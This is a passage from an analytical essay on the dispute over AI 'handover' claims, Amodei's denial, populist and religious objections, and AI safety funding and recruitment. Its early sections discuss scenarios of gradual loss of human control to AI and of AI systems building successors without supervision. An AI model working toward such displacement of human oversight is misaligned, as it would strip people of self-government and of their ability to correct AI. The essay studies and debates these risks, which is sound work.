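| Society should not accept a handover | Alexandr Wang, Meta | Yes | Competitor |
| A gradual handover is a terrible idea | Sam Altman, OpenAI | Yes | Competitor |
| Handover is a very common view in AI safety circles | Dean Ball, OpenAI | Yes | Competitor |
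| Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine human oversight | An Anthropic spokesperson | Yes | The company itself |
| AI should not govern people | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Yes | The company itself |

Mills's description of the anonymous evidence also varies, from a "common view" in one place to a consensus "among some employees" in another. The second is a weak claim, because a company with thousands of staff will contain some employees who agree about almost anything. The standard of handing over "some decision-making power" is also easily met. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, replies that he hands over some of it whenever he lets Claude write code.

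Mowshowitz thinks that "top AI executives" in the report mostly means OpenAI, whose staff often make this argument. Anthropic had gone public six days before Mills's report, and its rivals stood to gain if investors and voters saw it as the company that wants machines in charge. This commercial interest does not make the critics wrong, and Ball had been working on the subject for some time. In August, he asked in *Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026) how a free society could be restructured to preserve individual rights and agency.

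### Amodei's denial

Amodei replied on X the same day. He denied wanting people to "surrender human free will" to AI and called the suggestion "absurd". Axios said it stood by its reporting.

Amodei distinguished between governing and automating. *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea", the same phrase Altman used. Amodei said that AI should answer to "legitimate democratic processes", and compared the question to old arguments about autocracy. Even if a dictator could make decisions more efficiently, he argued, that would not justify giving up self-determination. He had a "mixed" view on letting AI complete whole tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He thought this would often save lives, but that society might have to slow some uses to protect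 jobs, or to stop AI from building its successors without enough supervision.

Amodei then accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning". He said they repeated slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (quoted in Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Mustafa Suleyman, who runs AI at Microsoft, an Anthropic competitor, agreed with him about the slogans. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) similarly suggests that the executives may differ less in what they do than in what they say.

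Williams does not believe the denial. He thinks it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that Amodei supports handover, and says other leaders at Anthropic have been more explicit. Mowshowitz finds that the denial matches everything else Amodei has said in public.

Amodei's earlier remarks, which Axios collected, mostly fit his distinction. In February he said that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, which describes handing over tasks. He has also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they will make worse decisions. His prediction that AI will one day lead research groups and order human scientists around fits the distinction less clearly, although a university could still close the laboratory.

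Amodei's 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace" is harder to place in this dispute. He imagines an economy in which AI systems distribute resources to people according to "what the AI systems think makes sense to reward in humans". He presents this as one possibility among others and says the AI's judgments could derive from human values. But deciding who gets what is a large part of governing, and people who depended on such a system for their income would find it very difficult to switch off. Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, reads the essay as a picture of people living under the care of paternalistic machines. Amodei does not propose that future, but he describes it without saying that it would be unacceptable.

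The most embarrassing document is a slide, released in litigation, that described Anthropic's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Mowshowitz traces it to a 2023 presentation about the company's safety policy and doubts that it had full corporate approval. The slide is good evidence that somebody at Anthropic found the idea appealing, or at least funny, in 2023, but poor evidence of the chief executive's beliefs three years later.

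### Does anyone have another plan?

Rejecting the idea of handing decisions to AI is much easier than explaining how to avoid it. Mowshowitz argues that, apart from not building superintelligence, every alternative he knows of is worse or unstable. He concludes that the companies have no real plan, and that their leaders talk about democracy because they know the public hates the idea of machine rule.

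Some of the field's most senior researchers reject handover. Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, has disavowed the "silent consensus". Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who has worked on safety at OpenAI, has gone further by sketching an alternative, in which people could use well-aligned AIs to monitor other AIs and stay far enough ahead to keep misaligned ones from becoming capable of endangering the world. He says AI is improving too fast for this to work without a limit on the rate of progress, and he does not know how to set one.

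People could also lose control without anyone deciding to give it up. A bank that lets AI approve its loans may take customers from one that waits for human managers, and a ministry that lets AI draft its rules may work faster than one that doesn't. Automating each task would be sensible, but after enough steps people might have little influence left over the economy or the state. The historian Yuval Noah Harari fears a similar outcome, in which nobody understands finance, politics or science any more. Amodei's distinction between tasks and government offers little protection, because no single step looks like a transfer of government. Alexandr Wang's slogan doesn't offer much either, unless Meta is prepared to lose customers to a company that automates more.

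### "Transhumanist" as a charge from the populist right

Some of Trump's supporters had been attacking AI companies as transhumanist for years before the word "handoverism" spread. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, has a transhumanism correspondent, Joe Allen, on his *War Room* programme. Bannon wrote the foreword to Allen's 2023 book, *Dark Aeon: Transhumanism and the War Against Humanity*. These critics use "transhumanism" to cover chatbots, brain implants and genetic engineering, and accuse a technological elite of wanting to replace ordinary people.

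The label fits Musk's brain devices well but most AI products poorly, since a chatbot does not alter anyone's body. It also conflates two aims that can conflict. People who want to enhance humans need humans to exist, at least at first, while successionists do not. The aims converge if the enhanced people end up as software, which is one reason the confusion persists. Gebru and Torres's TESCREAL argument, which comes from the left, also groups the two aims together.

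At least one AI professor has supported the more extreme part of the charge. David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that some people in the industry hope AI will replace humanity and see this as "the natural next step in evolution" (openparliament.ca). He said other motives include money and the fear that somebody else will build it first.

The populists are hostile to transhumanism but have still listened to transhumanists. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) lists Bannon, Whoopi Goldberg and Yoshua Bengio among the people who praised Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Bannon could ignore what Yudkowsky would like to do with a safe superintelligence because both wanted to stop the companies from building an unsafe one.

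Ball noticed this affinity before he joined OpenAI. He told 80,000 Hours that AI doomers are "more at home on the political right" than on the left. In his view, progressives in AI ethics hate technology too much to believe that large companies are about to do anything important with it. That is unfair to people such as Gebru, who builds technology herself. But a movement already suspicious of unelected elites has an obvious reason to oppose rule by machines those elites have trained. This opposition put Bannon at odds with the White House, whose officials were treating fear of AI as a hoax.

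### Religious objections

One religious objection is that people who want a superintelligence to rule them are worshipping something they made. The Vatican's 2025 note on AI, *Antiqua et Nova*, warns that substituting a human artefact for God is idolatry. Shullenberger makes a secular version of the charge, comparing the competition between Anthropic, OpenAI and Musk's company to the feuds of splinter sects. He argues that the industry used to build tools for other purposes but now treats superintelligence as the purpose. The engineers have encouraged this reading by talking about gods in boxes. But people use religious words for anything very powerful, and an engineer may say "god" only as shorthand for a system much more capable than any government.

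The other objection is about who has the right to rule. In an interview with Axios that Mills quotes, Wes Moore, the Democratic governor of Maryland, cited the Book of Genesis and said that God gave humanity dominion over the Earth, "not to robots, not to agents". On this view, humans get their authority from God rather than from good judgement, so it doesn't matter how well an AI would govern. Amodei reaches a similar position without appealing to God when he puts legitimacy above efficiency.

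Moore's and Amodei's arguments would diverge if a majority ever voted to let an AI govern. Under Moore's, the handover would still be wrong, because people cannot give away authority that God assigned to them. It is less clear whether it would be wrong under Amodei's, because it would result from a legitimate democratic process, even though that process might be the last.

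## What the labels did to funding and recruitment

The arguments over what AI safety is matter largely because they affect who gets paid and who joins the field. Funding is easier to trace than recruitment. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a guide for grant seekers, lists gifts that add up to about $566 million in 2025. About 72% of that came from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy.

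### Where the money comes from

The field was tiny until recently. According to early estimates collected in *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, the Centre for Effective Altruism put worldwide spending at about $9 million in 2017, and 80,000 Hours later estimated that effective altruists alone had spent about $40 million in 2019. A comment under the same piece says that in 2024 Open Philanthropy gave $63.6 million and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly distributes Jaan Tallinn's money, gave $13.2 million.

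| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Main source of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | Rich donors it advises |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | Jaan Tallinn, joined by Moskovitz in 2026 |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | Its stake in OpenAI |
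| Nine others | $62 million | $338 million | Various |

The figures for different years aren't comparable enough to calculate a growth rate. The 2024 estimates cover only work on risks from advanced AI, while Coefficient's 2025 figure includes $85 million from a fund for all global catastrophic risks. The 2026 column consists mostly of plans. Coefficient's billion covers all catastrophic risks, Longview has taken down the page that gave its target, and by November the OpenAI Foundation had not published the AI grants it said in June it was finalising. If every plan were carried out, Coefficient's share would fall to about 54%.

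The number of funders also overstates the number of independent sources of money. Moskovitz supplied $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round. Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million of the $20 million that the US National Science Foundation announced for AI safety research. The Navigation Fund, technology entrepreneur Jed McCaleb's foundation, once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but Manifund reports that this seems not to have happened.

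The table leaves out governments and companies, which spend enough to change the result. In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for an AI taskforce, well over twice what Open Philanthropy spent on AI safety that year. In October 2026 Nvidia promised British researchers computing time worth $250 million over five years for work on the safety and security of AI agents. The 2023 overview estimated that four AI companies spent about $32 million a year on their safety teams, but it assumed that Anthropic's team had between 10 and 40 people, so the figure must be far too low by now. The 72% is therefore a share of philanthropic grants, and nobody has a reliable figure for the whole field.

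The definition of the field also affects the result. The overview excludes work on fairness, privacy and jobs, and says it will therefore concentrate on effective altruist funds and the top AI companies. A count that starts from effective altruist funds will show that effective altruists provide most of the money. The overview also leaves out of its chart the largest gift it mentions, $665 million in cryptocurrency that the Future of Life Institute received in 2021. That was nearly twice what Open Philanthropy had ever spent on AI safety, though the institute has been slow to spend it and listed only $7 million in grants for 2025.

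### The grant to OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended a grant of $30 million to OpenAI over three years. In return, Holden Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board and, with one other director, was to oversee its safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than the money.

Good Ventures, the foundation that funded the grant, classed it as work on risks from advanced AI. On the same page, it noted that most of OpenAI's work was on "advancing the state of the art in technical AI research". The grant was for general support, so OpenAI could spend it on making AI more capable, and Open Philanthropy would still record it as safety funding. The $9 million estimate for 2017 seems to exclude the grant, since a single year's payment was larger.

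Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, wrote that the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He argued that OpenAI wanted acceptance as an AI safety venture, because the sum was too small by its standards to be the goal. He thought the two organisations were exchanging "mutual validation". If he is right, this is the clearest example of someone trading a label for something else. But he inferred the motive from the size of the grant, and OpenAI could also have wanted the money and the advice.

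### What FTX took away and Anthropic may add

The FTX Future Fund, Sam Bankman-Fried's grant-making body, opened in February 2022 and had given about $32 million to AI safety by August. Open Philanthropy spent $46 million on AI safety in all of 2023. The Future Fund's grants included $5 million for Elicit, a research tool, $1.5 million for alignment theory at Cornell, and $250,000 for a survey of AI researchers by AI Impacts.

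FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11. Recipients had to return many of the donations made in the three months before that date, so the overview stops counting in August and does not estimate how much they lost. They would have lost this money whatever they called themselves, but their ties to effective altruism help explain why so many of them relied on the same donor.

Anthropic's stock market listing could bring in far more. The shares its founders have pledged to give away were worth about $79 billion at the last private price. If a tenth of that went to AI safety over ten years, it would come to about $790 million a year, not far below Coefficient's whole budget for catastrophic risks in 2026. This is not a forecast, since the founders may give elsewhere or not at all. An organisation that hires now because it expects this money would be making the same bet that others made on FTX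 in 2022.

Some funders are trying to limit their ties to AI companies. The Astralis Foundation, which funds AI safety work in Europe and Asia, takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. When Coefficient invests in a for-profit AI company, it now donates its stake to the Against Malaria Foundation by default, so that its AI policy grants do not depend on the company's success. This addresses one conflict of interest, but Coefficient's staff still have friends and spouses at AI companies.

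### How a funder decided who was an expert

Open Philanthropy had to decide whose opinion on AI safety to trust before it could fund work on it. *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025) compares how effective altruists make such decisions about tropical diseases, meat grown from animal cells, and AI safety. Its AI section draws on 46 interviews with people in effective altruism, existential risk studies and transhumanism, held in California and England between 2016 and 2021, and on 15 additional interviews.

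Karnofsky had at first declined to recommend MIRI. He wrote that he knew little about AI, so he looked to people who should know more, and few of them endorsed it. He also thought that if MIRI's staff had rare insights, they should have been able to turn them into impressive achievements or affiliations. By 2016 he had changed his mind. The Future of Life Institute's open letter and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had led him to conclude that no academic field was "the locus of relevant expertise" on the risks of advanced AI, and that nobody had clearly thought more about them than Bostrom and MIRI's staff. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $14 million between 2016 and 2023.

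MIRI still lacked credentials, but Karnofsky had decided that nobody had the right ones, which put self-taught researchers on the same footing as professors. This is what Gieryn calls expansion into another profession's territory, except that a funder moved the boundary. Karnofsky had a reasonable case, since many AI academics were still unfamiliar with basic ideas about alignment when Field surveyed them years later. But a funder that pays for a new field will later consult the experts it has paid for, and their agreement with its original view is weak evidence that the view was right.

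Taillandier and colleagues found that effective altruists were redefining expertise in other areas too. Specialists had introduced the label "neglected tropical diseases" to attract money to illnesses overshadowed by HIV, tuberculosis and malaria. Max Dalton, who had studied philosophy, politics and economics and later ran the Centre for Effective Altruism, counted those three as neglected in his calculations because they were also short of money. Cultured-meat engineers complained that effective altruists were dogmatic and lacked training, although one admitted that they had "brought in a lot of dollars". One interviewee said that the main advocates of every cause were outsiders: hedge fund staff had started GiveWell, philosophers had started Giving What We Can, and Yudkowsky had left school early.

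Outsiders working on tropical diseases could find out that they were wrong. For example, Giving What We Can lowered its estimate of how much good deworming pills do after others found errors in the original figures. There is no such check on the claim that an AI safety grant has made extinction less likely. Taillandier and colleagues conclude that Open Philanthropy relied on something closer to an investor's intuition for these grants, accepting that many would fail if a few might achieve a great deal.

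### Grants won and lost

In Taillandier and colleagues' interviews, the closest case to someone losing a grant because of a label is a computer science professor who said that "maybe if I were a better person" he would spend more time on AI safety. He thought that if he did, his funding would stop and he could no longer support so many students. This loss was only a prediction, and he expected it to come from working on the topic, not from being called an effective altruist.

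Definitions affect funding more directly. Coefficient's Project Tailwind offers founders of new AI safety organisations from $200,000 to more than $200 million, and automatically filters out proposals unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI. An organisation that audits hiring software for racial bias may be doing AI safety on Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition, but it cannot get this money. Another of Coefficient's open calls covers events on effective altruism and related topics, so the unpopular label helps those applicants qualify.

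One donor's limits can also restrict the whole field. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders*, Open Philanthropy said that Good Ventures was "not well-positioned to support" some organisations and areas, and asked other donors to fund them. An organisation in one of those areas loses its best chance of a large grant, however good its work is.

In the clearest documented case of a lost grant, the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew its recommendation for John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, on October 3, 2026, over public statements that it called "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". Two months earlier, the Long-Term Future Fund had closed and the Transformative AI Fund had replaced it. The new name no longer refers to longtermism, but the outgoing managers gave more mundane reasons for the change, including institutional friction over grants to individuals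 and companies. None of these cases involves a funder turning somebody away for being an effective altruist.

### Four ways into the field

The best-known study of how people enter AI safety is by Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton. It appeared in the same special issue as Gebru and Torres's TESCREAL paper, and Tech Policy Press interviewed Ahmed and Torres about the issue in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*. Ahmed's team asked how an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge, sustains itself. In *Episode 101* of the philosophy podcast Overthink, Ahmed says they began in 2022 by looking at what the FTX Future Fund was paying for. They also interviewed people in the field and analysed four places where the community forms.

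Many recruits first encounter AI safety through online forums and career advice. The paper describes a hypothetical computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the forums and takes a job at a technology company to reduce the risks of AI. 80,000 Hours helps with the last step through its job board, which lists vacancies at places such as OpenAI, Anthropic and the British government. It also teaches newcomers to compare problems by their importance, tractability and neglectedness. Ahmed says that when her team began, the advice was that everybody was working on AI ethics and nobody on existential risk, so the student should choose existential risk. The advice therefore also taught newcomers to see the two as separate fields. Ahmed points out that AI safety is no longer neglected.

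Forecasting makes the choice feel urgent, because a near date for AI surpassing people is a reason to change careers now. Someone who estimates that date has already accepted that AI will surpass people. Ahmed says the community has also set up its own polling organisations, whose figures reach journalists and policymakers. The same few donors often fund such work. Open Philanthropy, for instance, recommended $6.3 million over three years for the Forecasting Research Institute.

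Research papers bring people in because anyone can post one. Members, often unpaid, post work on forums without peer review and quickly build on each other's ideas. This makes research unusually accessible to a student without a supervisor. But the easiest way to contribute is to extend an existing argument, which means starting from its premises.

Prize competitions attract people who would never have read the forums. The organisers choose the problem, and entrants have to take it seriously long enough to attempt an answer, but their answers can undermine the organisers' assumptions. Open Philanthropy ran a contest that invited challenges to the beliefs behind its own AI grants and received 135 entries. It also gave a separate $75,000 prize to the Forecasting Research Institute for a tournament it had not funded. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the community simply rewards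 agreement, although Open Philanthropy did choose the winners.

Ahmed and colleagues explain well how the community passes on its ideas. But their study started from a list of projects chosen by an effective altruist billionaire, which will be full of people close to effective altruism, so it is less useful for estimating how much of AI safety belongs to that community. Ahmed is also a critic, and told Overthink that institutions "so quickly fell for this hype". Yet she describes most of her interviewees as very earnest, and says that not all of them were effective altruists or longtermists. She recalls people who wore the movement's merchandise but said they did not identify with it and just liked the community. Many seemed to be looking for somewhere to discuss these worries without being mocked.

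People inside the field accept much of this. *What were mistakes of AI Safety field-building?* (2025), a post on a rationalist forum, agrees that AI safety emerged from the rationalists and effective altruists, and says they did "a pretty good job overall". *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes rules to guard against a monoculture, such as requiring researchers to share their materials publicly so that outsiders can check them. This would help with bad experiments but do less about shared assumptions, since a researcher can publish all their code without asking whether the question was worth studying.

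### Who the recruits are

There is better survey data on effective altruists than on AI safety researchers. Taillandier and colleagues cite the movement's own 2019 survey, but don't give its sample size. Respondents were mostly white, male, on the left and aged 25 to 34. More than 90% had a degree, and 20% had attended one of the world's top 20 universities. The 2024 survey that Forlini cites found much the same. Ahmed noticed that recruits to AI safety had usually studied computer science, engineering, statistics, mathematics or physics, and occasionally philosophy, but based this on interviews rather than a count.

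In summer 2023, the training programme MATS accepted about 60 of its 460 applicants, or 13%. Transformer reports that applications rose roughly twentyfold over about three years.

Figures on what participants do afterwards are harder to interpret. EA Crux Project's *Field Building Analysis*, which compiles other people's estimates, says that 37% of a 2022 group from BlueDot, which runs introductory courses, went on to work full-time in AI safety. It puts the whole field at about 1,100 full-time workers in 2025, 600 of them technical. Longterm Wiki's *80,000 Hours* attributes more than 3,000 significant changes of career plan to that charity, based on the charity's own reporting. We can't tell from the 37% or the 3,000 how many of these people would have gone into AI safety anyway, and people who sign up for a course on AI risk are already more likely than most to want a job in it.

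These numbers also can't be combined to give the share of AI safety researchers who call themselves effective altruists, which would settle many arguments. A survey of the movement misses researchers outside it, and a count of MATS applicants includes people who may never have heard of effective altruism.

### Did the label bring people in or keep them out?

Effective altruists often say that AI safety would barely exist without them, because nobody else would pay for it. This is mostly right for the early years. Transformer reports that federal agencies have shown little interest in alignment research, which leaves most organisations dependent on donors worried about advanced AI. *How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023), an essay by a critic of the movement, likewise calls the neighbouring field of existential risk "funded, populated, and driven by EAs".

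There were exceptions even then, such as Elon Musk's $10 million in 2015 and the cryptocurrency the Future of Life Institute received in 2021. By 2023 "nobody else" was no longer true, as the British taskforce shows. Organisations can now combine money from several kinds of funder. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Schmidt Sciences and a fund supported by AI companies among the research group's backers. It is impossible to say whether the newer funders would have come without a field to invest in. Early on, the movement supplied a few rich people who believed the argument, though they could have believed it under another name.

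Critics make the opposite claim, that the movement kept good people out. The evidence is mostly testimony about hiring. Alex Altair, who was recruiting for a research team, told Transformer that it is "so much easier" to take on someone he already knows, because he would have to vet a stranger. METR, which evaluates AI models, has hired former staff of Coefficient, Longview and 80,000 Hours. *casebash's Shortform* argues for more care in hiring, because an organisation whose staff leave to speed up AI will find it harder to raise money. That is a sensible worry, but checking candidates' values favours people who already know how to talk about them.

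However, applications to MATS grew twentyfold in roughly the three years after FTX collapsed, when the movement's reputation was at its worst. That would be surprising if the association had put most people off. But ChatGPT was released in the same month as the collapse, which could explain some of the growth. Application figures also don't include people who stayed away, so interest might have grown even faster without the association.

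Two of Taillandier and colleagues' interviewees show how moral arguments can both draw researchers to AI safety and put them off. A graduate student had resisted the case for AI safety because it seemed to conflict with what he knew about machine learning, but population ethics, particularly the moral importance of future people, changed his mind. The professor who feared for his funding also thought of AI safety as a moral calling, and he stayed away from the field.

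The FTX bankruptcy provides evidence about the effect of funding that doesn't depend on testimony. People who received grants shortly before August 11, 2022 were much more likely to keep them than people who received theirs shortly afterwards, and the date had nothing to do with the quality of their work. Comparing where the two groups work now would give a fair estimate of the money's effect, but not of the label's. To measure the label's effect, a programme such as MATS could advertise the same fellowship with and without a mention of effective altruism, and count the applicants for each version.
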